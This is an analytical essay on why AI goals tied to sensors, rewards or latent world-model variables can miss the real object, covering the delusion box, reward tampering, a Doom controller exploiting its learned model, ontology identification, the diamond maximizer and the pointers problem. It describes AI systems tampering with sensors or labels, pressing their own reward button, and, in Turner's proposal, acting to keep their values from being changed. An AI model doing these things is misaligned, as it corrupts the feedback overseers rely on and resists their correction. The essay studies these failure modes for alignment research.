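Hibbard's later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, acknowledges that the method requires an accurate model, but argues that agents with inaccurate models have simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a fair answer for models that make false predictions, but it doesn't cover the planner that chose the glass replica, which made no false predictions.

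### Reward tampering and rewards for beliefs

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues put such problems into a common framework, which they revised in 2021. A reward function is usually a program that turns information about the environment into a number. An agent can tamper with the program or with its input. An agent has less reason to tamper with the program if it judges every plan by its current reward function, because rewriting the program then does not raise a plan's score.

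The delusion box lets an agent tamper with its inputs. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid and earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. The agent can see only four squares at a time. Whenever it visits a certain square, a fake diamond appears in its view and stays there, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

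To find out when an agent has an incentive to do this, they draw diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. Influencing something can be a means to reward only if a chain of arrows runs from an action, through that thing, to the reward. In the grid, a chain runs from the action to the lens, then to the observation and the reward. This shows only that the incentive may exist. An agent that shares its camera with the reward function also has a reason to keep the lens clear, because it needs to see where it is going. This restraint disappears if the reward function has its own camera.

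Their main remedy builds on Hibbard's. An agent that predicts future observations can keep a summary of what it has learned, called a belief state. This might be a list of probabilities, one for each possible arrangement of the grid. The reward function reads the belief state instead of the latest observation. An agent that has just taped a picture to its lens can still believe, correctly, that the goal area is empty, so it gets no reward for the picture.

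The reward function must match the way the model encodes its beliefs. Suppose one model records 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while another records it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model will encourage the opposite behaviour if the agent switches to the second, although nothing in the world has changed. An agent that foresees this may have an incentive to prevent changes to its model. Everitt and colleagues show that this incentive disappears if the agent plans as though it will always use its present model, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

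The beliefs must also contain the relevant fact. If the agent learns its model by predicting observations, training encourages the model to represent progress on a task only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress. The grid meets this condition, because a fifth fake diamond clears the lens and the agent then sees where the real diamonds are. The vault may not meet it. If no future image would distinguish glass from diamond, learning to predict images does not train the model to distinguish them.

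### A policy that worked only in the model

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a game-playing program entirely inside a learned model and found that high scores there did not always carry over to the real game. They used a scene from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play, encoded each frame as a list of 64 numbers, and trained a model to predict the next list and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller inside this model and moved it to the real game.

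In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed. This doesn't work in the real game. To make the model harder to exploit, the researchers raised its temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into its predictions.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
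|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controller trained at the lowest temperature scored nearly perfectly in the model, but in the real game it scored below 210, the score for random play. At that temperature the model's monsters never fired, whatever the player did. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller scored higher in the real game than in the model. Above 1.15, the model was too hard for the controller to learn much.

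*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case as one where the agent "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network". Those quirks were errors of prediction, like those in the door task, not errors of reference.

### Planning toward a goal image

A robot's task often has no ready-made score, so many researchers give the robot a picture of the desired result instead. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes one such system. Its developers trained an encoder on over a million hours of video. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on under 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. The recordings included the arm's position, but not its intended task or whether it had succeeded.

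The planner chooses an action as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current camera frame and the goal image into two arrays of 360,448 numbers each.
2. The planner samples a batch of candidate action sequences at random.
3. For each candidate, the predictor computes the array that it expects for the final camera frame.
4. The planner adds up the absolute differences between this predicted array and the goal image's array. The total is the candidate's cost.
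5. The planner keeps the cheapest candidates, samples new ones around them, and repeats this several times.
6. The robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan, takes a new picture, and starts again.

In symbols, the cost of the action sequence a is

$$E(a) = \lVert P(a;\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

where P is the predictor, s is the arm's position, z is the encoding of the current frame and z_g is the encoding of the goal image. With 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, the planner needed 16 seconds per action.

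The developers tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. The arm reached a target position every time. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. A model trained to imitate human operators succeeded in 15% and 10%. Grasping was less reliable, at 65% for the cup and 25% for the box. The pick-and-place tasks also needed two extra pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The developers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

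Successors include *LeWorldModel* (2026), which presents a much-studied small model whose encoder and predictor learn together from pixels, and *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which organizes its predictions around objects. Slot-JEPA succeeded on 86.1% of a set of robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, an updated version of the 2025 model. Giving V-JEPA 2.1 a new predictor while keeping its representation and cost function raised its success rate to 58.3%, so a good part of Slot-JEPA's gain came from better prediction.

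### What the distance refers to

Suppose the owner of the vault gave such a planner a photograph of the diamond on its pedestal as its goal. V-JEPA 2-AC encodes each frame separately, so any two scenes that look the same to the camera have the same encoding. Its predictor forecasts the encodings of future frames, and the planner scores a plan by how closely the forecast matches the encoding of the photograph. A glass replica that looked exactly like the diamond would match perfectly. So would a looped recording, if the predictor had learned how looping affects the camera's images.

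Engineers call these encodings latent because no sensor outputs them, but they are still functions of the camera image, so an objective defined over them closes neither of the two gaps between the camera and the diamond. Hibbard's agent did better because it scored a variable that kept its value when the agent overrode the sensor. The flaw did no harm in the robot experiments because the arm could only move objects around a table and could not interfere with the camera feed.

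A more ordinary problem is that the latent distance between encodings may have little to do with the task. As *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) explains, the search ranks plans only by this distance, so anything the distance leaves out has no effect on the choice. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) points out that one can sometimes read an object's position and orientation accurately from an encoding even though they barely affect the distance. A plan that leaves the object in the wrong place can then score almost as well as one that succeeds.

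*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) separates this problem from prediction error. Without using any predictions, the paper draws a ball at every permitted position in a walled environment, encodes each picture, and measures the distance from each encoding to that of the goal. Near the goal, this distance is often a good guide, but farther away it can favour a position that looks similar to the goal but is on the wrong side of a wall.

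Several repairs work well. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) replaces the straight-line distance with the shortest route through a network of neighbouring encodings from the training data. This raised LeWorldModel's success rate on the most distant goals from 27% to 95% in a two-room task and from 81% to 100% in a reaching task, without retraining. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) also leaves the model unchanged, and measures distance only along directions that reflect how the task unfolds. Hu and colleagues instead train the encoder so that distances between encodings correlate with distances between the true states.

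The shortest-route method corrects the planner's estimate of the distance to the goal, while the goal remains a picture. The method of Hu and colleagues ties the encoding to the objects, but only for properties that somebody can measure during training. Measuring a block's position is easy, but determining whether a stone is a diamond is harder.

### Do learned models contain the right variables?

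Designers could instead look for the part of the latent state that stands for the object they care about, and define the objective over that. Good performance doesn't show that the model has such a part. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) gives examples of models that supported successful control in simple simulated tasks without accurately capturing how the environment works. Those that learned from pixels had particular trouble recovering velocity.

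*world2vec* (2026) states what a fully faithful model would need. Let g be the process by which a physical state produces an observation, and h the encoder, so that r(s) = h(g(s)) is the latent state for the physical state s. The model is faithful if r is invertible, so that no two physical states share a latent state, and if

$$r(\phi_t(s)) = F_t(r(s))$$

where φ_t is what the world does in time t and F_t is what the model predicts. In other words, letting the world run and then encoding the result must give the same answer as encoding first and then running the model. The latent state is then just the physical state in different coordinates.

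The vault fails this test when glass and diamond look alike, because g maps two physical states to the same image and no encoder can tell them apart. Looping a recording causes a different kind of failure because it changes g itself. Even if a model passes, anyone could scramble its coordinates, adjust F_t to match, and get another model that passes, much as Putnam could shuffle the referents of words. To use the model, designers need a way to recover the physical quantity from the latent state.

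The usual tool is a probe, a small model that learns to predict a physical quantity from the latent states of a larger model whose weights stay fixed. A linear probe can use only a weighted sum of the latent numbers. Researchers often report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

Probing results depend heavily on the kind of probe and how much data it is trained on. In *PhyLatent* (2026), a linear probe of LeWorldModel on a cube task reached an R² of 0.27 when trained on 1% of the available examples and 0.74 when trained on all of them, with the model unchanged. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) compares LeWorldModel with a faster variant on a block-pushing task. A linear probe recovered the block's angle better from the original, while a nonlinear probe recovered it better from the variant.

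A stronger probe is not always better, because it may learn the quantity itself instead of finding it in the model. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) compared linear probes with fine-tuning, which continues to train the whole model on the quantity in question. In one model that had learned to predict the orbits of planets, a linear probe's estimates of the gravitational force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values on orbits unlike those in training. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. The fine-tuning examples all had a star of the same mass, and fine-tuning erased much of the model's information about speed and distance.

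Fine-tuning misled in the opposite direction on a simulated supernova. The models predicted the explosion badly, so linear probes found almost no trace of its internal energy, with a correlation of about 0.2. Fine-tuning raised this to 0.71, which would suggest that the original models had learned something they had not. Internò and colleagues conclude that probes should be simple and leave the model unchanged. This seems right as a way to avoid overstating what a model has learned, but they accept that a linear probe can miss a quantity that the model encodes in a more complicated form.

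### Readable and used

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, tested what determines whether a world model represents a quantity. In their simulation, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. One model received touch sensor readings but learned to predict only image encodings, and a linear probe could not recover stiffness from it (R² of −0.01). The probe reached 0.43 on a model that learned to predict touch without receiving it, and 0.50 on one that both received and predicted touch. Stiffness hardly affects how an object moves, so a model can predict the images well without representing it. The experiment illustrates the condition that Everitt and colleagues had placed on beliefs.

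The same pattern appeared in recordings from real robots, which also showed that a high probe score need not reflect anything a model has learned. A probe on an untrained network that received force readings recovered the current force with an R² of 0.91, because the network's random weights passed the input along. The R² fell to −0.16 after the network was trained to predict only images, but was 0.88 when it was trained to predict force as well.

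Tan and colleagues also checked whether the models' forecasts depended on each quantity as the physics does. A linear probe recovered much less about drag from one model than the observations contained, yet that model's forecasts of glide distance fell with drag at 1.04 times the true rate. They trained another model with extra targets meant to make the hidden quantities easy to read. A probe then recovered drag almost perfectly from gliding objects, but the model forecast that objects with more drag would glide farther. For mass, the extra targets raised the probe's R² from 0.10 to 0.48 but did not reduce the error in the predicted effect of a push.

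These experiments used small models of a two-dimensional world, and larger ones may do better. But the results matter for anyone who hopes to find a "diamond" variable with a probe and make it the objective. The probe shows that the variable tracks the diamond in the test scenes, but a planner needs it to track the diamond in forecasts of what its own actions would do. Neither a good probe score nor accurate forecasts of familiar behaviour predicted how well a model in these experiments would forecast the effects of a new action.

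## The diamond maximizer: keeping a goal when the model changes

Suppose designers find the right variable in a planner's world model and define the objective over it. If the planner keeps learning, it may switch to a better model that has no such variable, and then it can no longer compute its objective. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that uses a classical physics model and has to keep a region of space at a set temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not distinct objects, it can no longer determine which states have the right temperature.

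A goal about observations doesn't have this problem, because camera images and reward numbers are the same whatever model the agent uses to predict them. But an agent with such a goal may tamper with its sensors, so de Blanc wanted to carry the original goal over to the new model instead.

### A map between two models

De Blanc worked with finite-state models, which have a fixed list of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces an observation. For each action x, a matrix T^x gives the probability of each new state given the previous one. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state.

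Call the old model 0 and the new one 1. The agent has a utility function U₀ over the old states and needs one over the new states. De Blanc looked for a map φ that translates each new state s into a set of probabilities over the old states. The utility of s is then an average:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_{o} \phi(o \mid s)\, U_0(o)$$

The difficulty lies in choosing φ. De Blanc required it to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone had labelled their states. If the models are nearly identical, φ should also pair their states up almost one to one. He therefore asked how well each model could do the other's work. To predict an action's effect in the new model, one can translate the state into the old model with φ, apply the action there, and translate the result back with a second map ψ. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in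 the other direction, and the two models should also agree about observations. So φ and ψ should make this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_x \Big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi)$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as the second becomes a worse approximation of the first.

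De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, produced this as its best map:

| Square in the new model | Square in the old model | Utility |
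|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc also noted that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is less accurate for the middle square, which comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

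He called the method ad hoc. It covers only finite-state models that share the same sensors and actions, and the search is too slow for large ones. It would also fail the owner of the vault. Suppose the old model has two states, "diamond on the pedestal" and "empty pedestal", and the new one adds "glass on the pedestal". If glass and diamond look the same and respond the same way to everything the agent can do, the best map sends both to the old "diamond" state. The agent then values glass as much as diamond. This mapping is faithful to the old model, which had no separate state for glass, but the owner wanted a diamond.

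### Why diamond

In 2015 Yudkowsky posed a harder version of the problem. The task is to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond if it ran on an unlimited computer. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and the utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way. (The central atom of a neopentane molecule also qualifies, but only one in five of that molecule's carbon atoms does, so a maximizer would do much better with diamond.)

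Diamond was chosen because it is easy to define. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a life go well, so a failure to program that goal might only reflect how complicated human values are. A failure to program the diamond goal must have another cause, and because the program has unlimited computing power, that cause can't be that the right calculation would take too long. In a further simplified version, the program runs on a computer outside the physical world and meets no other agents like itself, so it does not have to reason about damage to its own hardware or about rivals that can predict its choices.

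According to Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, the programmers may still not know what the universe is ultimately made of. And even if they know exactly what diamond is, they may not know how to find it in the agent's model.

### Programs that predict without mentioning diamonds

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, illustrates the second unknown. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards in response to its actions. Shorter programs start with more weight, and programs that predict wrongly lose it. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward across the remaining programs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this as maximizing expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a bounded variant, AIXI-tl, which considers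 only programs up to a given length and running time.

To make AIXI pursue diamonds instead of reward, programmers would need a way to read the number of diamonds out of each program. They know what a program's output means, because it has to match the bits arriving from the webcam, but they don't know what anything else in the program means. One program might contain a model of every atom in the room, in an unknown format. Arbital describes another that simulates a huge universe, finds a superintelligent civilization in it, and gets that civilization to predict the webcam's next bit. No general rule for counting diamonds covers both programs, because in the second a utility function would have to decode the civilization's thoughts, which might not include a concept of diamond.

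*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends the theory of AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of utility functions, partly because designers may want to specify an agent's goal themselves. This doesn't remove the obstacle, because these functions still assign a number to a history of actions and observations, and a diamond is not an action or an observation.

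### AIXI-atomic

An obvious response is to allow only programs whose contents the programmers can read. Arbital describes hypothetical programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei. They build AIXI-atomic, a variant of AIXI whose hypotheses are all simulations of universes made of classical atoms. Each simulated atom has a type number for its element and a list of the atoms bonded to it. Carbon is type 6, so the utility function counts type-6 atoms whose list contains exactly four other type-6 atoms. The programmers also supply a rule for translating simulated light on the webcam into predicted webcam data.

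The utility function now works on every hypothesis the agent can consider. But the real world has nuclei and quantum fields, and no arrangement of classical atoms behaves like that by itself. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation in its hypothesis space is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to maximize diamond in the universe that it believes contains this computer, and nobody can predict what that would lead it to do in ours.

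AIXI-atomic's predictions can be excellent throughout. Its trouble can equally be described as one of belief or of desire. The expected utility of an action a splits into two parts:

$$P(\text{atomic})\,E[U \mid \text{atomic}, a] + P(\text{quantum})\,E[U \mid \text{quantum}, a]$$

AIXI-atomic gives quantum worlds a probability of zero, so they contribute nothing to its expected utility. An agent that believes in quantum worlds but gives them all the same utility would make the same choices, because their contribution is the same whatever it does. In that sense AIXI-atomic cares only about carbon that is a basic ingredient of the universe, which doesn't exist in ours.

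Today's physicists could write a better list of ingredients. But quantum field theory is less than a century old, and the new list would fail in the same way if something more fundamental turned out to underlie it.

### Rebinding the goal

A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and would go on making diamonds. Arbital calls adjusting the goal in this way "utility rebinding" and states that nobody has a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's criterion is arguably a candidate for very small models, but it could not help AIXI-atomic, which never adopts a new model and so has nothing to translate.

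Rebinding can also require a decision about values. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it discovers carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. The definition with "any number of neutrons" includes carbon-14 only because its author already knew about neutrons. Programmers who had only heard of atoms could not have included that phrase, so their goal doesn't specify whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts.

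Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People are used to caring about whole human minds. Then they learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of them, including empathy and the ability to plan, but not recursive language. The facts may be clear, but people still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees. One suggestion is to separate the two tasks by first finding a rule that rebinds "carbon" to the ordinary kind, and then finding a way to spot unclear cases and ask about them.

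Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argued that the problem is actually several problems, some much harder than others. A new model may describe the same things in finer detail, as when nuclear physics replaced atomic theory. In other cases the old and new categories may be incommensurable, or the level of detail may stay the same while the context changes, as when a pointing finger is harmless in one culture and insulting in another. A goal may also turn out to have no object, such as "find my sister" for someone who has no sister. De Blanc's corridor belongs to the easiest group, so success there is weak evidence that the others can be solved.

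A realistic planner would need rebinding long before it discovered new physics. It could not track every atom, so it would model wings when designing an aeroplane and atoms when doing chemistry. Arbital calls this a multi-level map. Whenever the planner found a way to represent diamonds with less computation, it would have to rebind its goal to the new representation. When the Arbital article appeared, there was no accepted theory of how to assign probabilities across such levels. The article suggests starting with only two levels and having the agent fill in the lower one only where it needs to.

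### Looking for the diamond again

Arbital discusses several ways to find diamonds in whatever model the agent has learned. The first is to restrict the agent to hypotheses written in a causal language, such as networks of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Unlike AIXI-atomic's language, such a language can describe almost any environment. The hope is that the best explanation of the observations will contain a category for diamond that a program can find. But the best network may make its predictions by simulating some other kind of program, and the search for diamonds would then have to start again inside that program.

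If the language works, the designers could search the model for something that fits a description, and repeat the search whenever the model changes. For carbon, Arbital suggests looking for things made of six smaller things of one kind, near six of a second kind and six of a third, and bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedral structure. This applies the description theory of reference to a machine, and it has a familiar weakness, because the designers must already know roughly how the model will represent the parts. A description can also easily miss cases. If the three kinds are electrons, protons and neutrons, this one excludes carbon-14, which has eight neutrons.

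Another option is to define diamond as the cause of certain labelled pictures, much as Kripke's chain of use leads back to the person whom the parents named. A picture has many causes, including the light and the photographer, so the definition still has to specify which one is meant. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a stranger objection, which applies to agents advanced enough to reason about distant superintelligences. A distant superintelligence could run many simulations of agents just like this one, with the same observations. The agent could not tell whether it was one of the simulated copies, and might conclude that the most probable cause of its pictures was something the superintelligence had chosen. The objection matters only for very capable agents, but the diamond maximizer is one of them because it has unlimited computing power.

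Finally, the agent could ask its programmers what they meant, but it may have the same problem identifying the programmers. If its goal describes them as made of carbon atoms, it may not recognize them once its model contains only quantum fields. Defining them as whoever types at a certain terminal would give the agent a reason to take over the terminal.

A commenter on the article objects that this makes the problem look harder than it is. The process that first taught the agent what a programmer is can teach it again under the new physics, though more likely its beliefs about the word will adjust by themselves. On this view, the difficulty comes from the toy example, because "diamond" is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition by hand. The commenter adds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have the same response, but accepts that there is some real problem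 in getting agents to care about things in the world. Arbital lists ontology identification among the problems that designers are more likely to avoid in practice, for example if they can read changes to the model as fast as the agent makes them.

The comment is a persuasive argument against hand-written definitions. But it relies on the learning process instead, which has to learn the right thing from examples that people provide.

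### The button at the end of the chain

Yudkowsky's example of the strawberry and the button shows why this is difficult. The label is the last link in a chain:

strawberry farm → strawberry → strawberry on the pedestal → labeller sees it → labeller classifies it → labeller presses the button

A concept can account for errors made earlier in the chain than the link it refers to, but not for errors made later. Suppose that among 1,000 labels, the labeller mistook a wax strawberry for a real one eight times and pressed the wrong button four times.

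| Concept | Labels it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Strawberry on the pedestal | 988 |
| Object that makes the labeller think of a strawberry | 996 |
| Whatever gets the button pressed | 1,000 |

A learner that also prefers simple concepts might still choose the first one and treat the 12 errors as exceptions. But specifying which 12 of 1,000 labels are wrong takes about 91 bits of information, so the learner will choose the third concept if it takes fewer than 91 bits more to specify than the first. With ten times as many labels and the same error rate, this threshold grows roughly tenfold. A model of the labeller may take too many bits to specify for a learner that knows nothing about people, but a learner that already has such a model for other purposes only needs to refer to it. Yudkowsky expected the danger to appear when a system that had learned "strawberry" properly during development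 later came to understand the labeller.

Experiments make things worse. Suppose the system is uncertain whether the label means "the labeller thinks it is a strawberry" or "the button gets pressed". It can test this by pressing the button itself when there is no strawberry. The label comes back positive, which supports the second hypothesis, but the experiment has interfered with the channel that was supposed to carry information about what people meant. Giving a second person an override button only adds another step to the causal chain that produces the label.

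Yudkowsky discussed several responses besides limiting the concept's complexity. A conservative system would stay close to the training examples, such as by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. A system could describe the competing interpretations to people in words, without trying them out. Designers could also forbid the concept from depending on the system's model of the labeller. This rule may be hard to enforce, because the system could instead rely on very complicated properties of the object that amount to a description of what fools her.

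Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* proposes a test for any solution. In the test, a learner has a causal model of its surroundings, can form concepts at any level of that model, and can deceive its own sensors or make fake objects. The solution passes if the learner still pursues the real object.

### Training an agent to value diamonds

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) that ordinary training methods might be enough to produce an agent that makes a lot of diamonds because they are among the things it values. He did not aim for a maximizer, which he considered an unnatural target. The proposal describes how training could go but does not report an experiment.

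1. A large model learns to predict images and text that contain more about diamonds than usual, and so forms a concept of diamond. It also learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk toward diamonds because they want them.
2. Reinforcement learning rewards the robot for approaching diamonds and penalizes it for approaching sapphires, chairs and white shiny objects that are not diamonds.
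3. The tasks become harder, from walking to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and then solving real-world mazes, with a diamond and a reward at the end of each.
4. The agent eventually understands its own training. It predicts that losing its interest in diamonds would lead to fewer diamonds, so it acts to keep that interest.

Turner expected the second step to produce a simple tendency to approach nearby diamonds. He calls such a tendency a shard, meaning an influence on decisions that certain situations activate. Because the shard uses a concept the model already has, nobody needs to define diamond or decide in advance which impurities are acceptable. The agent seeks typical diamonds, as people do. Acting on this concept keeps earning rewards, so training creates little pressure to replace it with a stranger one as the model grows.

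Critics replied that the labelling problem still applies. If people sometimes reward the wrong object, a shard that matches their errors will get more reward than one that tracks diamonds. Turner answered that this early in training the agent already has a concept of diamond but none of the labelling process, so training should favour the simple concept. That fits the calculation above, in which a model of the labeller is favoured only once it is easy enough to learn. The critics' best response was that the agent does not need to model the whole process, because people's mistakes follow simple patterns, such as a tendency to favour well-cut stones, that are easy to learn from the start.

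The critics also pointed out that the agent is rewarded for approaching diamonds, not for making them, so it might want diamonds nearby and have no interest in creating more. Turner agreed that making diamonds could be added to the tasks, though he expected the agent to develop that interest anyway. They worried too that the harder tasks would create many other goals, and that nobody could predict which would survive once the agent began to resolve conflicts among them. Turner thought a strong diamond shard would reject any settlement that led to few diamonds. This is plausible if that shard is dominant by then, which is part of what the critics doubted.

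The proposal also depends on early learning having a lasting influence. One commenter suspected that this influence shrinks in very large networks, where each update is small and training strengthens every concept that would have helped. *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* (2023) raises the broader objection that the approach relies on steps nobody yet knows how to carry out.

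Turner listed a change of ontology among the open questions. An agent that thinks of itself as a robot may discover that it is really a program spread across a server farm, and it is then unclear what being "near" a diamond means or whether the shard would still activate. His proposal therefore replaces the problem of defining diamond with questions about how concepts form and persist during training. Researchers can study those questions in existing models, which is an advantage over AIXI-atomic.

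### Searching for things that people can handle

In *Half-baked idea* (2025), the pseudonymous writer Q Home returns to the problem of finding the right variable. The example is a camera in a room full of animals, which appear on the screen as shapes with certain properties, such as moving continuously and within a certain range of speeds. Q Home proposes having the AI search for the world model that contains the most objects with those properties. The search should favour a model of the world over a model of the screen alone, because a model of the world also contains the animals that the camera misses. The search would need a limit on the model's complexity, since otherwise the AI could add any number of such objects.

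Commenters objected that atoms, cells or quantum fields might satisfy the properties too, and that people would have to solve most of the problem themselves when choosing the properties. A longer version, *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (2025), partly addresses this by ranking variables by how easily people can understand and influence them. A diamond as a cloud of atoms ranks high, a single atom in it ranks lower, and quantum entanglement between its atoms and other things ranks lowest. The AI would first build a model from the easiest variables, then gradually add harder ones. People could not have come to value something they could never perceive or affect, so the things they care about should be among the first variables in the model.

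This is a good argument for looking at stones before atoms, and unlike AIXI-atomic it does not require knowing the final laws of physics. But pictures of diamonds and pieces of glass are as easy to handle as diamonds, so they rank just as high. Q Home compares the search to cheating at a video game by scanning the computer's memory for a number that falls with every lost life and rises with every extra one. The scan often finds two candidates, the number of lives the player really has and the number shown on the screen. The player can tell them apart by changing each in turn and seeing which one keeps the game going.

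## The pointers problem as stated in 2020, and the replies

De Blanc's agent had to carry a goal from its old model of the world to its new one, and it could inspect both. An AI that works for a person has a harder task, because the goal is defined in the person's model of the world, which neither the AI nor its designers can read. They mostly have to infer the goal from what the person says and does. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth described this situation with a simple mathematical model of a person. He took the name from earlier articles by Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who later became one of his main critics on the subject.

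### A person as a textbook agent

Wentworth treats the person as an ideal Bayesian agent, which updates its probabilities correctly on its evidence and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Its world model is a causal graph, a set of variables X joined by arrows from causes to effects. One of these variables is the agent's own action, X_a. The agent sets it to whichever value x maximizes

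$$E[u(X) \mid do(X_a = x)]$$

Here u is the agent's utility function, and E is the average according to the agent's own model. The "do" means that the agent sets the variable instead of observing it. Seeing a barometer fall is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. People are not ideal reasoners, but assuming they are is useful because any problem that remains can't be due to human irrationality.

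A person's model covers far more than she could compute. Wentworth compares it to an infinite list in a computer program. The program stores a rule for generating the items and works out only the ones it needs, which programmers call lazy evaluation. Likewise, a person answering a question thinks only about the few variables that bear on it.

She can treat her utility function the same way. Suppose it adds up how well things are going for everyone in the world:

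$$u(X) = \sum_i f(X_i)$$

If a decision affects only person 3, the other terms are the same for every option, so the agent only needs to compare f(X₃). Wentworth cares whether a random person in Mumbai is happy, but he never has to think about that person, because his choices have no effect there that he could predict. An agent like this can value the happiness of people it has never thought about and does not know exist.

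Most of the variables in the model are latent. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. So the agent's utility depends mostly on quantities that it has to infer and may never learn. Wentworth came to this idea while reading economists on how firms set incentives, which is difficult when nobody can tell afterwards who made a mistake, or sometimes even how good the outcome was. For example, someone might pay to have her name engraved on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If a technician removes the plaque just before launch, the customer does not get what she wanted and may never find out.

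Wentworth then asks "what functions of what variables (if any)" in the environment, or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in the agent's model. He also asks what "correspond" means, and how to turn the correspondence into an objective for an AI. He asks about functions of variables because one latent variable may correspond to a combination of many others. He adds "if any" because some latent variables, such as those for ghosts and perpetual motion machines, probably correspond to nothing. Trees are a more hopeful case, because even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that they form a repeating pattern, and that examining one tree tells you something about the others.

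He calls these variables pointers because, to the agent, they seem to refer to things in the world. Someone thinking about a tree feels that she is thinking about the tree itself, not about a variable in her head.

### Valuing the real state of things

Wentworth finds a tension between two claims that both seem true. First, people value the actual state of the world, not their estimate of it. Someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago wants the friend to be alive and happy, and a convincing false report would not give her that. Second, the things people value are defined only within their own models. The inputs to their values are things like friends and trees. A complete physical description of the world can't be the input, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields.

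If both claims are true, it is unclear what it would mean for someone's values to be satisfied in reality. Wentworth calls this a type error, a programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input. His example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe they are, but there are no ghosts for an AI to help.

A second example shows what goes wrong when an AI uses the person's estimate instead. The AI shows her pictures from different possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. None of the pictures show it, so she ranks that world as highly as a similar one without the genocide. When she sees mass graves, usually in pictures of news broadcasts, she ranks the world low. The AI concludes that she wants to keep mass killings out of the news.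 It has learned what affects her estimate of her utility, E[u(X)], rather than u(X) itself. But as Wentworth points out, this diagnosis assumes that u(X) has a real value that the estimate can differ from.

Some commenters rejected the first claim. One argued that people care about the truth only because it affects what they will believe later. If a friend pretends to be happy for a year and then admits to having been depressed, the news hurts, and people want to avoid such discoveries. This explains the case of the friend fairly well, but it explains the plaque less well, since the customer cares whether her name is on it even though she expects never to find out.

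### Why neither model will do on its own

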